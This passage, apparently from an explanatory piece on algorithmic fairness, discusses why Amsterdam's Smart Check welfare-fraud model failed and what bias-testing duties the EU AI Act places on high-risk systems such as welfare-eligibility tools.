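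Smart Check would have failed even if nobody had cared about fairness, because it was a poor tool that didn't reduce investigations or find more errors. Smart Check also shows that satisfying a formal criterion on test data guarantees little about the next group of applicants, especially when they differ from the people in the records. Measuring the criterion was still worthwhile, since it revealed the caseworkers' bias and gave the city a reason to stop before the model screened everyone. But the Participation Council objected to the city's suspicion of people on welfare, not to how evenly the model distributed that suspicion, so no result on the four measures in the table could have answered its objection. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

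### Bias duties in the EU AI Act

A system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, as would many tools for hiring and credit scoring, because the high-risk category includes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also guard against feedback loops. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them process sensitive information such as ethnic origin for these checks, which removes one obstacle to measuring any group criterion. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of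 certain decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't specify a fairness criterion or set an acceptable gap, so Amsterdam would still have had to choose between the measures in the table. The city had already done much of what the Act will require. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists data protection and human rights assessments for Smart Check, which is now marked "out of use". The Act's duties will make more difference to less careful governments. Rotterdam, which scored its welfare recipients for years, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.
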